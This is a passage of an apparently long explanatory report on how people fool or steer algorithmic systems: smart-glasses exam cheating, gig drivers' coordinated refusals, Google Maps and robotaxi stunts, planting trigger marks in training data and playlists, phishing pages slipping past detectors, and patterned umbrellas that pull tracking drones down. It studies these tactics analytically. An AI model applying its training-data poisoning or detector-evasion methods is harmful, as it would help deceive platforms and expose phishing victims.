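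Both bodies still allow exceptions that determined cheaters could exploit. ACCA offers remote exams in countries where it has no test center, but cancels the result of anyone who takes the exam outside the country they booked. The LSAT's exceptions cover people who live far from a center and some medical needs, according to Krinsky's *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*.

At a test center, the operator controls the room and the computer, but candidates still bring in their own bodies and clothes. Smart glasses with a camera and a link to a chatbot can look like ordinary glasses, so an invigilator may see them and suspect nothing. Under Gilmer and colleagues' classification, they are a non-suspicious input. They cost money but take no skill to use.

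In England, phones and other smart devices accounted for 2,225 cases of student malpractice in the summer 2025 exams, or 44.3% of the total, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual must move really fast on smart tech cheating, says chief regulator*. That count includes only detected cases, and the category covers far more than smart glasses. JCQ's *Unauthorised Items poster* (2026), which UK schools have had to display outside exam rooms since September, lists smart glasses among the banned items. In November, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, wrote to the exam boards about wearable technology. The boards must train invigilators to deal with it before the summer 2027 exams, according to Tes' *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating using wearable tech* (2026).

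Times Higher Education's *'Checkmate' looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) quotes an assessment expert who called a smart-glasses case in New Zealand "the tip of the iceberg" and doubted that bans would solve the problem. Nobody has published a figure for how often invigilators miss such glasses. If the training in England works, recorded cases should rise in 2027, but they would also rise if more students cheated this way. Exam boards could tell whether detection had improved by sending volunteers into practice exams wearing the glasses and counting how many the invigilators catch, much as Twente did with its six cheaters.

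## What can people achieve by acting together?

The cheaters at Twente could compare ideas, but each had to get past the software alone. When a group coordinates, no member has to do anything that looks suspicious. Logging out of an app, turning down a delivery and playing a song are ordinary acts that operators allow. The effect comes from how many people act, when they act or what signal they have agreed to share.

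In 2014 a band asked its fans to stream silent songs that were each 31 seconds long. Spotify paid for any stream longer than 30 seconds, so the band earned royalties. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) includes this among 30 cases collected from forums, newspapers and academic papers. It describes what each group did but not how well it worked, which people have seldom measured.

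### Drivers and couriers

Uber raises fares in an area when passengers outnumber available drivers, which it calls surge pricing. The software counts drivers as available if they are logged in, so some drivers have agreed to log out together, wait for fares to rise and log back in. *Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) uses interviews and posts on drivers' forums to document how drivers game Uber's system. The interviews and posts show that drivers tried to trigger surges, but not how often fares rose or how much of any rise the drivers caused.

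A single log-off could just be a driver going to lunch, so Uber can recognize the tactic only when many drivers log off in the same place at about the same time. Rosenblat, a researcher who has studied Uber drivers, reports that the company has threatened to deactivate drivers for "manipulating" surge. Even if Uber doesn't penalize the drivers, the tactic can fail because the fare depends on the passenger's location, not the driver's.

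In 2019 two Pennsylvania drivers for DoorDash, the largest US food delivery company, noticed that when one driver declined an order, the app offered it to another for slightly more. The two, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, started a Facebook group, #DeclineNow, which urged members to reject any order under $7, when the minimum was $3. Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021) reported that the group had 40,000 members by April 2021, but found no reliable way to measure its impact.

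Members told VICE that their average pay per order had risen significantly. Their average would rise even if DoorDash never raised its offers, because a driver who rejects the worst orders is left with better ones. To show that the group had changed DoorDash's offers, someone would have to compare its pay for similar orders in areas with many members and areas with few.

Sigg and colleagues modeled the campaign instead. In their model, the platform offers each order to a random idle driver at a base pay *r*, and each refusal raises the pay by *δ*. Members of the campaign decline until the pay reaches a threshold *τ*, while other drivers accept immediately. An order reaches the threshold after *Z* = (*τ* − *r*)/*δ* refusals. If *r* is $3, *τ* is $7 and each refusal adds 25 cents, *Z* is 16.

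If members always make up a share *q* of the idle drivers, the chance that an order reaches $7 is *q*¹⁶. The average number of refusals is *q* + *q*² + … + *q*¹⁶, which gives these results:

| Share of idle drivers who decline | Average final pay for a $3 order | Orders that reach $7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3.25 | almost none |
| 80% | $3.97 | 3% |
| 90% | $4.83 | 19% |
| 95% | $5.66 | 44% |

The campaign therefore needs most of the drivers in an area. DoorDash reported more than 6 million drivers in 2022, so 40,000 members spread evenly across the country would have had almost no effect. Cameron, a Wharton researcher interviewed by Marketplace, said the tactic can work, particularly in very small areas such as the founders' own.

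In practice *q* changes from moment to moment, because a driver who accepts an order is busy delivering it. When orders outnumber drivers, the non-members are soon all busy, and members get the rising offers. When drivers outnumber orders, a non-member is usually waiting to take the order before it reaches $7. Sigg and colleagues found that the campaign always raised average pay across all drivers, but joining paid off only if the surplus of drivers was small. They suggest that members work in shifts to reduce the surplus. Their model relies on the drivers' guess about how DoorDash sets pay.

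### Phones in a cart and clips in a tip line

One person can sometimes imitate a crowd. In early 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert pulled 99 second-hand smartphones through the city in a handcart. Google Maps estimates traffic from the number and speed of phones on a street, according to NDTV, so it registered the cart as a line of slow cars. The street turned from green to red on the map, according to the Japan Media Arts Festival, which gave the work an award.

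Allen reports in *Performance artist creates false Google Maps traffic jam alert* that the app diverted nearby drivers, but doesn't say how many. The false jam appeared only while Weckert's cart of phones was moving along an otherwise empty street, presumably because cars passing at normal speed would have shown that traffic was flowing. Weckert also needed a separate account and SIM card for each phone, according to Android Authority, so the trick took little skill but some money.

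A few months later, a real crowd flooded a police app. On May 31, 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, Dallas police asked the public for videos of illegal activity at protests. Fans of Korean pop music sent "fancams" instead, short clips of their favorite performers. One widely shared call to join in appeared at 6:38 that evening, and by 7:26 the police had announced that the app was down because of "technical difficulties", according to the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction. By that night the app had 516 reviews, averaging 1.1 stars out of 5, the Dallas Observer reported.

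The timing makes it plausible that the fans caused the outage, but the police did not confirm it. Nobody has reported how many clips arrived or whether the police lost any genuine tips.

Fortune (2020) reported that on June 3 the fans posted fancams under hashtags that opposed the protests, such as #bluelivesmatter. Their posts probably helped keep the hashtags trending, but anyone who clicked on a hashtag would have found pop videos among the political posts.

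### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began placing traffic cones on the hoods of Waymo and Cruise driverless taxis, which made the cars stop. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) describes this as a campaign against the expansion of the two companies' services. Neither company would tell the public broadcaster KQED why a cone stopped its cars. Presumably the software treats the cone as an obstacle and stops the car as the safest response.

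A reporter from the local news site Mission Local followed the group one night and watched four people on bicycles target three cars. Together the companies were running up to about 400 cars at night, so the direct disruption was tiny. The group's videos reached far more people, with millions of views, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*. Waymo called the protest vandalism. In August state regulators voted 3–1 to let both companies carry paying passengers at all hours. Shortly afterwards the state made Cruise halve its fleet because of a collision with a fire truck rather than the protest.

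One person can stop a driverless car with a traffic cone, so people need a group only to keep the tactic going and attract attention. In a 2025 stunt that did depend on numbers, the programmer Riley Walz arranged for about 50 people to order Waymo cars to one dead-end street in San Francisco at the same time. Walz said Waymo responded by suspending rides within two blocks until morning. The company could do that easily because all the orders came from one spot.

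### Planting a signal in the training data

The drivers, the fans and Weckert all influenced a system through the data it was receiving at that moment. A group can also change what a model learns, and *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how large the group needs to be.

Suppose a freelancing platform trains a model to label résumés with skills. Members of a group add the same unusual mark to their résumés and, where they can, change the label to one they want, such as "software developer". The group hopes that the model will learn to give that label to any résumé with the mark. The analysis uses these quantities:

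- *α* is the share of the training data that comes from the group.
- *P₀* is the distribution of ordinary data, before anyone changes anything.
- *g(x)* is résumé *x* with the mark added, and *y\** is the label the group wants.
- *f* is the model that the platform trains on the mixture of changed and ordinary data.
- *ξ* is the share of ordinary résumés that already look like marked ones.
- *S(α)* is the group's success, the probability that *f(g(x))* = *y\** for a résumé *x* drawn from *P₀*.

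If the model always picks the most common label for each kind of résumé, then

*S(α)* ≥ 1 − ((1 − *α*)/*α*) · *ξ*.

This follows from a majority vote among the labels given to each marked résumé. The group supplies examples with the label *y\**, and other people may supply examples of the same résumé with different labels. The group can lose the vote only where other people supply at least as many examples as it does. Other people's marked résumés make up (1 − *α*)*ξ* of all the data, so the group's losing examples can make up at most the same share. Dividing by *α*, the group's share of all the data, gives the largest possible failure rate, (1 − *α*)*ξ*/*α*.

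Suppose the group supplies 0.5% of the résumés (*α* = 0.005) and one ordinary résumé in 10,000 already has the mark. Then (1 − *α*)/*α* is 199, and the group succeeds at least 98% of the time. If one ordinary résumé in 100 has the mark, the formula gives no guarantee of success. A small group can therefore succeed if its mark is rare among ordinary résumés.

The formula would guarantee success even to a single person whose mark nobody else uses, because it assumes a perfect model. Real models can overlook a pattern that appears only once. Hardt and colleagues also analyzed imperfect models and found that the guarantee weakens as the model gets worse.

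"Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning" tested its theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, using a small language model that assigned up to ten skills to each résumé. When a group could change both the text and the label of its résumés, it almost always got the label it wanted with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. When it could change only the text, it needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the target label, or between 1% and 5% of all the data. Even then, the model usually included the label among its predicted skills but did not reliably rank it first. Training the model for longer made the group more successful.

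The text-only result is probably closer to what real freelancers could achieve, since a platform may not let them choose the labels it trains on. In both versions, the researchers trained the model on the altered data themselves. A real platform might remove the odd marks first or not train on the data at all, as *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) also points out.

Freelancers also want the label to bring in income. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of how predictions change the things they predict, relates a group's success at getting the label to its members' income. If the label brings in extra income *β* and the mark costs nothing, members gain at least *S(α)·β* on average. A group that always gets the label still gains nothing if clients ignore it.

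### Sixty playlists

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied fans who want a streaming service to recommend a new song. Each fan adds the song to a playlist they already own. The researchers took a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed and trained it on a public set of a million Spotify playlists.

The study measured amplification, (*S(α)* − *S(0)*)/*α*, where *α* is the share of training playlists the fans control and *S* is now the share of other people's playlists for which the model recommends the song. A value of 1 means that the song's share of recommendations matches its share of the training playlists. Fans who controlled as few as 60 playlists reached an amplification of up to 25, and the model recommended their song up to 40 times as often as an average song that appeared equally often in the training data.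 The effect was still small in absolute terms, since with 0.025% of the playlists and an amplification of 25, the model would recommend the song for about one playlist in 160.

The gain came from where the fans put the song in each playlist, which they chose using information about how common other songs were. Small groups that placed the song at random gained nothing. Random placement began to work once a group had about 0.1% of the playlists, though less well than coordinated placement.

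The recommendations hardly got worse for anyone else, so the service would have little reason to notice. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that one person who controls many playlists, or an artist who is already popular, could use the same method. The playlists dated from 2010 to 2017, and the researchers did not test the method on a live service.

### Evidence from live platforms

No published test of the theory seems to have involved an organized group on a live platform. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024) comes closest in studying how groups organize, with a case study of how music fans in several cultures plan joint campaigns and work out how platforms rank content. It does not separate the effect of those campaigns from a song's ordinary popularity.

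A field experiment provides better evidence that a live system learns from its users' behavior. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that sent sleep reminders to reduce late-night viewing. Late-night use instead rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. The reminders changed what people did, and the recommender learned from the new behavior and reinforced it. The experiment supports the assumption that a platform trains on changed behavior, but not the claim that a small group can steer the platform, because nobody had organized these users or wanted this result.

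### Free riders

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that people with a shared interest often fail to act on it, because each can enjoy the benefit while leaving the work to others. Hardt and colleagues apply this to their groups. A person who joins gives up *c* and gains *S(α)*, the group's success rate, while an outsider still gets a fraction *γ* of that gain. Joining is worthwhile only if *S(α)* > *c*/(1 − *γ*). If *c* is 0.3 and outsiders get half the benefit, the group must already succeed more than 60% of the time. If outsiders get 80% of the benefit, the threshold rises to 150%, so joining is never worthwhile.

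#DeclineNow tried to solve the problem with discipline. Moderators suspended people who questioned the $7 minimum, and one former moderator told Bloomberg News, "It has to be all of us, or it doesn't work." She later quit over the group's toxic atmosphere. The law professor Veena Dubal told Bloomberg that such campaigns struggle to hold together without some kind of penalty. DoorDash also keeps recruiting new drivers, who don't know about the campaign and accept the orders that members decline.

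### Leaks to the operator

A group that wants thousands of members has to advertise, and the operator can read the advertisements. Closed communities that use code words face a similar problem when they recruit. The Rideshare Guy's *DoorDash and Dashers Battling Over Low Paying Orders* quotes a driver who complained that people publicizing the campaign would ruin it for everyone else.

DoorDash shows drivers only an estimate for orders with larger tips. According to WHYY's *Why DoorDash drivers went on strike*, the company told NPR it does this because many drivers would otherwise keep declining orders without high tips. DoorDash also gives "Top Dasher" status to drivers who accept at least 70% of offers.

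Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, interviewed 17 managers from ten food and grocery delivery platforms. The managers described noticing workers' tactics, interpreting them and often changing the system in response, so platforms learned from the tactics which gaps to close. These accounts come only from managers, who may not know about tactics that still work.

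An operator can also weaken a group without knowing that it exists. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies what happens when a platform trains a model with differential privacy, which adds random noise and limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. The platform may adopt it to protect users, but the limit also applies to each member of a group.

### Groups working against each other

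Several groups may try to influence the same model without knowing about each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), Karan, Karahalios and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with two groups that wanted different labels and used different characters as their marks. Each group succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone, but only about 25% of the time when both acted at once. The software that splits text into pieces for the model treated the two characters as identical, so the model received one mark with two conflicting labels. With another pair of characters, the groups did not interfere with each other and sometimes helped each other.

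*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to groups that want different labels. For a perfect model, a group's guaranteed success falls by a further *ξ′* · (*α′*/*α*), where *α* is the group's own share, *α′* is the combined share of the groups that want other labels, and *ξ′* is the largest share of any other group's data that could pass for this group's. If a single rival group is the same size and half its data could pass for this group's, the guarantee falls by 50 percentage points. Groups could avoid such clashes by telling each other which marks they use, but the more people who know a mark, the easier it is for the operator to discover and filter it.

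## Why do real evaders prefer simple tricks to the attacks studied in laboratories?

Drivers log out of an app, protesters carry umbrellas and soldiers paint stripes on trucks, and none of them needs to know how a model works. Most research on fooling models instead studies small input changes that an attacker computes from the model itself.

Gilmer and colleagues summarize the usual recipe. The attacker starts with an input *x* that the model gets right, such as a photograph of a stop sign with the correct label *y*. The attacker then looks for the small change *δ* that makes the model's mistake as large as possible:

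*δ\** = argmax *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), over all *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is, and *ε* limits the size of the change. To find *δ\**, the attacker usually computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how much a slight change to each pixel would push the model towards an error. For this, the attacker needs a copy of the model, or of a similar model that makes the same mistakes, and control over the pixels the model receives.

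### The stop sign

Researchers often justify research on laboratory attacks with the example of a stop sign altered so slightly that people notice nothing, but a self-driving car drives through the junction. Gilmer and colleagues compared this with knocking the sign over. The subtle alteration takes effort and expertise, may not work on the model in the car, and has to work in different light and from different distances and angles. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works regardless of light or viewing angle.

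Wind can knock over road signs just as vandals can, and some junctions lack a sign they should have. Manufacturers therefore have to build cars that stay safe when a sign is missing, which also limits the harm a vandal can do. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that hardening a detector against tiny changes would be an improvement if it made the detector worse at recognizing ordinary signs.

### The cheapest act that pays

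The stop sign example suggests that an evader picks the lowest-cost trick whose expected gain exceeds its cost. Let *b* be the value of getting past the system, *p₀* the chance of getting past it without a trick, *p* the chance with the trick, and *c* the trick's cost. The trick is worth using if (*p* − *p₀*)·*b* > *c*.

Suppose a phishing page, a fake website that imitates a bank or shop to steal passwords, earns its maker $200 if it gets past a detector. An unaltered page has a 10% chance of doing so.

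| Act | Chance of getting past | Cost | Expected gain over doing nothing | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude change to the page's appearance | 50% | $5 | $80 | $75 |
| Computed change | 90% | $150 | $160 | $10 |

Both acts pay, and the phisher chooses the crude one. If the operator blocks it, the computed change becomes the cheapest act that pays.

If the page is worth $2,000 instead, the computed change nets $1,450 and the crude one $795. The rule therefore describes people who stop at the first profitable trick. A well-funded evader with a lot at stake, such as an army, has reason to compare all the options.

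Operators weigh costs as evaders do. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that companies will pay for a defense only if it costs less than the losses they expect from the attack.

### Phishing pages that beat a commercial detector

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence on what real evaders do. The researchers worked with a security company whose detector flags pages that visually resemble well-known brands' pages. The detector had more than 9,000 misses in one month. Two researchers examined 100 phishing pages that got past it in July 2022 and tried to work out what each phisher had done.

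The phishing pages contained 147 recorded changes, with more than one on some pages. About two thirds affected the company's name or logo, which phishers had restyled, blurred, stretched, replaced or left out. The rest included cropped images and patterned backgrounds. Most people would notice many of these changes, and none of them requires computing a gradient.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that helps explain why crude changes are enough. The detector compares a page with the websites of known brands and produces a confidence score. It blocks pages with high scores, lets through those with low scores, and queues the rest for human review, though users can still open the queued pages. A phisher therefore only has to bring the score below the blocking threshold, not as low as a harmless page would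 score. Companies set that threshold high because false alarms annoy customers.

Most of the pages that Draganovic and colleagues obtained from the middle range were poorly made. Some phishers may have evaded the detector by accident, because a sloppy copy of a bank's website doesn't look much like the original. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they could only infer what the phishers intended.

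The sample that Draganovic and colleagues studied may also leave out the most skillful evaders, because a company can only hand over misses that it later noticed. At that company, a page with a well-computed change might score so low that no reviewer would see it. The 100 pages show that crude tricks work and are common, but they don't rule out evaders who compute gradients.

Phishers also have to deceive people, and crude changes can make that harder. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) asked 470 people to tell phishing pages from real ones. Participants spotted a selection of the 100 pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages. The researchers also made four kinds of altered page, and only the kind with added typing errors was clearly easier to spot. Participants knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert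 than people usually are online.

### Half a million phishing pages

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested detectors on a much larger scale. From July 2021 to July 2023, they gathered 451,514 phishing pages that imitated 270 brands. They used these pages to test seven detectors, most of them from research papers. One was so slow and expensive to run that they tried it on only 4,190 pages.

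The phishing detectors performed 20.7% worse than in their published results. Phishpedia caught about 70% of the phishing pages but wrongly flagged 16% of legitimate ones. PhishIntention wrongly flagged none of 2,500 legitimate pages but caught only about half of the phishing pages.

Part of the fall had nothing to do with evasion, because the detectors had learned only 110 of the 270 brands. Phishpedia caught 88% of the pages that imitated those 110 brands.

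To find other causes, the researchers read 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors. Four of the detectors compare logos, and between 35% and 76% of the pages each of these missed had a visible change, such as a different color or background, or a logo in an unusual place. Some of these changes were probably not evasion. For example, 19% of the pages Phishpedia missed had an outdated logo, which the phisher may have copied from an old version of the site.

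The other missed pages had logos that looked right. Phishpedia flags a logo when its similarity to the real one reaches 0.83, and 190 of 206 such pages scored between 0.6 and 0.83. Ji and colleagues suggest some attackers may be designing logos to fall just short of the threshold. But these scores are weak evidence of this, because any logo that looks right and still gets missed is likely to score a little below the threshold.

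The researchers then made their own alterations to the logos of 110 brands and paired the pages with lookalike web addresses. Phishpedia flagged 68% of the unaltered pages, 59% of those with computed changes and 53% of those with visible changes. The most damaging visible change reduced the figure to 11%. PhishIntention flagged fewer pages overall but in the same order, at 24%, 21% and 19%. Stronger computed attacks might have done better, but in this test computed changes gave a phisher no advantage over visible ones.

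### Patterns on a Jeep

Armies have more money and more at stake than phishers, so they might find computed attacks worthwhile. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, examines this possibility for RAND, an American research organization. In its scenario, an enemy tries to hide a valuable vehicle from US software that analyzes camera images, radar images and intercepted radio messages.

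They first tested how much an attacker needs to know, using a simple image classifier that was right 73% of the time. An attack computed with full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy to 8%, and an attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data still cut it to 18%. Keeping the design and data secret would not have been enough to protect this model, although its training data may have been unusually easy to imitate.

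Using the attack outdoors was much harder. The researchers had full knowledge of three vehicle detectors and computed colorful patterns to distract them. When they added the patterns to images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. The researchers then printed the patterns, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. The patterns confused the detectors at low altitude but not above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve them. At realistic surveillance distances, a pattern might have to be as large as a football field, which is too large for a moving vehicle.

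Video also gives a detector many chances to identify a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues calculated that at 30 frames a second, even a pattern that worked on 99% of frames would let the detector identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. They assumed that errors in different frames are independent, but successive frames look almost the same, so errors would probably come in runs and leave longer gaps between identifications.

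One test compared a computed attack with three crude changes to recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. Software that identifies speakers was right 82% of the time on the original recordings.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the computed attack's inventors designed it to fool software that transcribes speech, not software that identifies speakers. But the attack also failed when the researchers played it into a microphone and sent it by radio, because the added noise drowned it out. Its main advantage was stealth, since the crude changes left statistical traces an operator could look for.

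Zhang and colleagues concluded that computed attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They did not study decoys, which Ukraine has used against Russian crews. They noted that computed attacks on speech software were improving quickly, and that a newer one worked over the air without access to the model.

### Evaders face whole systems

Laboratory studies usually test a model by itself, but an evader faces a system with many parts. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that it is unclear how the attacker usually assumed in laboratory studies relates to models in actual use.

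Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to find out what access outsiders have. All six types of attack they considered were possible in some companies. But research often assumed that the attacker could alter a large share of the training data or send the model a huge number of test inputs, which few companies allow.

Access is especially limited in network intrusion detection, where software watches network traffic for signs of a break-in. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that attackers can't see the model's gradients and that the systems aren't designed for outsiders to query. It considers simple, blind changes the most practical attack.

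Other parts of a system can also give an evader a way around the model. PhishIntention checks whether a page asks for login details, and a page that doesn't can pass even if its logo closely matches a known brand's. In Ji and colleagues' sample of 4,190 phishing pages, 2,155 did not appear to ask for login details. The check helps explain both why PhishIntention had no false alarms and why it missed so many phishing pages.

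Phishers can hide a page from the detector altogether. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied phishing messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months, after the messages had passed every security layer. Many phishers use cloaking, which shows security software something different from what the victim sees, so the researchers had to build their own tool to analyze the messages.

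Whole systems can also be harder to beat than a single model. Zhang and colleagues point out that a printed pattern does not affect radar, so an evader must fool several sensors at once if the operator combines them. But combining sensors badly creates new failures. In 2018 an Uber test car with a camera, radar and laser sensor killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times and each time discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Nobody was trying to fool the car, and testing any one sensor's model would not have revealed the problem.

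### Computed once, used by many

The strongest evidence that computed attacks can work in the field comes from *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), which tested a patterned umbrella against drones that follow a person automatically. Such a drone draws a box around the person in its camera image and flies forward or back to keep the box the same size. When the person opens the umbrella towards the drone, the computed pattern on the umbrella makes the software draw a smaller box. The drone reacts as if the person were moving away and comes closer, until someone can catch it or it crashes.

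The researchers first tested the umbrella on a drone they had built themselves, with tracking models they knew in full, and it always pulled the drone close enough. They then tried it on three commercial drones, two from DJI and one from HoverAir, without access to their software. The umbrella drew in these drones too, and the researchers demonstrated captures and crashes. Both police and stalkers use tracking drones, so the umbrella could help someone escape arrest or harassment.

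This result is compatible with RAND's. Xie and colleagues mainly considered drones within 20 meters (about 66 feet), and RAND's patterns also worked below about 100 feet. An umbrella is also large compared with the person under it, and its owner can point it at the drone.

Designing the FlyTrap umbrella took expert work, but using it takes almost none. People who used CV Dazzle make-up or ghost plates didn't have to do the technical work either. Many users can also share the cost of a design. One that cost $50,000 would add $5 to the price of each of 10,000 umbrellas. However, as with CV Dazzle, a pattern computed for one kind of software may fail on another.

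### AI assistants

AI assistants can now write and run the code for a computed attack, so an evader may no longer need an expert or a ready-made tool. If an assistant cut the cost of the computed change in the phishing example from $150 to $20, the phisher's net gain from that change would rise from $10 to $140. The crude change nets $75, so a phisher who compared the two would switch.

There is little evidence yet that real evaders have adopted the attacks studied in laboratories. People do pay for AI "humanizers" that rewrite AI-written essays to get past detectors, but these tools need no access to the detector. In 2025 Ji and colleagues used a neural network to redraw the text in logos, but the phishing detector Phishpedia flagged 71% of the altered pages, slightly more than the 68% of unaltered ones. The test covered only 41 logos. *A No-Defense Defense* reported in 2026 that there was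 no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but it relied on 2023 work by Apruzzese and colleagues, which predates today's AI assistants.

Assistants also make crude tricks easier. An evader can use one to generate hundreds of versions of a page or message and try them until one gets through, without computing a gradient. Assistants don't remove the main obstacles that RAND found, which were distance, viewing angle and radio noise. Any shift towards computed attacks will therefore probably appear first in text, web pages and other digital files, where the evader controls exactly what the model receives.

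## How long do the tricks keep working, and do stronger models end them?

CV Dazzle make-up worked for a few years, until the security industry changed its face detectors. Other tricks presumably stop working eventually too, but hardly anyone records when they start and stop. The best evidence comes from a few studies that followed one online community for years, and from games, where every win and loss is recorded.

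### What sets the speed of the cycle

Someone finds a trick and shares it. As more people use it, the operator notices and counters it, and the evaders look for a replacement. This cycle is called counter-adaptation.

Evaders usually learn whether a trick worked before the operator does. A Roblox player sees at once whether the chat filter has replaced a message with hash marks. The operator can't tell a missed violation from a harmless message until a user reports it or someone checks a sample by hand.

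Suppose the operator takes *n* days to notice a trick and *r* days to release a fix, and evaders then need *g* days to find the next trick. Evaders have a working trick for a share (*n* + *r*)/(*n* + *r* + *g*) of the time. These invented figures show what matters:

| Case | Days to notice | Days to fix | Days to find the next trick | Share of time with a working trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 7 | 4 | 90% |
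| Faster retraining | 30 | 1 | 4 | 89% |
| Faster noticing | 3 | 7 | 4 | 71% |
| Next trick is harder to find | 30 | 7 | 60 | 38% |

US Central Command's goal of building a new model in seven days would therefore help little against a trick that nobody notices for a month. It would help more against striped trucks, which Ukrainian drones film every day. Experts expect any one pattern to be short-lived. Fast retraining helps the operator most when the next trick is hard to find, because evaders with a spare trick can switch to it as soon as the old one fails.

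### Eating-disorder tags on Instagram

In 2012 Instagram began restricting tags that people used to share posts encouraging eating disorders. Chancellor and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had switched to altered spellings, which grew more complex over time. Participation and support were 15% to 30% higher in the communities that used the altered spellings.

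Posts with the altered tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts in the wider community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016). This doesn't prove that the restrictions made anyone's condition worse, because the most committed members may have been the most likely to adopt a new spelling. In that case, the restrictions mainly separated them from everyone else.

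A follow-up by Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) found in over two million Instagram posts that altered spellings became more frequent and moved further from the originals. Newcomers drove the change. Those who used the most heavily altered spellings tended to stay active longer, and their posts received more likes.

A small change in spelling was usually enough to get past a list of banned words, so the heavier alterations suggest that the spellings had also become a way to show membership. In that case, blocking a spelling may speed up the search for a new one, because members value being among the first to know it.

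The Georgia Tech team suggested leaving the tags searchable, showing links to help organizations, and offering recovery-related terms in the search box. The operator can then still see where the community is, and the community's members have less reason to move.

A more recent paper, *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos*, describes the same cycle but gives no figure for how long a sign lasts. When platforms ban altered spellings, people invent more of them or adopt everyday words that a platform can't block without removing harmless posts. The paper says that studies of this content can take more than one to two years to reach publication, so a model trained on published examples starts out of date. It proposes a collection that people with firsthand knowledge of the community would keep updating, with clinicians judging which posts promote an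 illness.

### Anti-computer chess

Chess programs of the 1990s searched a limited number of moves ahead and scored the positions they reached. They calculated short sequences far better than people but missed plans that took more moves to work than they could search. Strong players responded with "anti-computer" chess, in which they locked the pawns together, avoided exchanges and prepared an attack slowly.

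Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, beat the program X3D Fritz this way in 2003, while it moved its pieces back and forth without a plan. In 2008 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura won a fast online game against Rybka, the strongest program of the time, in 271 moves.

By then the method was already failing in serious matches. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2, and top players largely stopped playing such matches on even terms. Faster computers searched deeper, so they detected more of the slow plans. Some developers also tuned their programs to keep positions open, and in 2020 the leading program, Stockfish, began scoring positions with a neural network.

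The trick disappeared because deeper search fixed the weakness it exploited. A player who had locked the position also still had to beat a program that made fewer mistakes every year.

### OpenAI Five's public games

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five each defend a base. OpenAI Five, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI then let anyone play against it for four days to see whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently. Alex Irpan, an AI researcher, had predicted after the championship match that somebody would find a "cheese strategy", an odd trick that the program handled badly (Irpan, 2019).

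Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games and lost the other 42 to 29 different teams. The wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned. Without those, the program lost about 1% of its games.

People needed 459 games to beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot for the first time, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. But a single team accounted for ten of people's 42 wins (Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days*, 2019). ONE Esports reports that the team used the same strategy every time. It avoided fights, attacked in several places at once and used invisibility, which the bot handled poorly.

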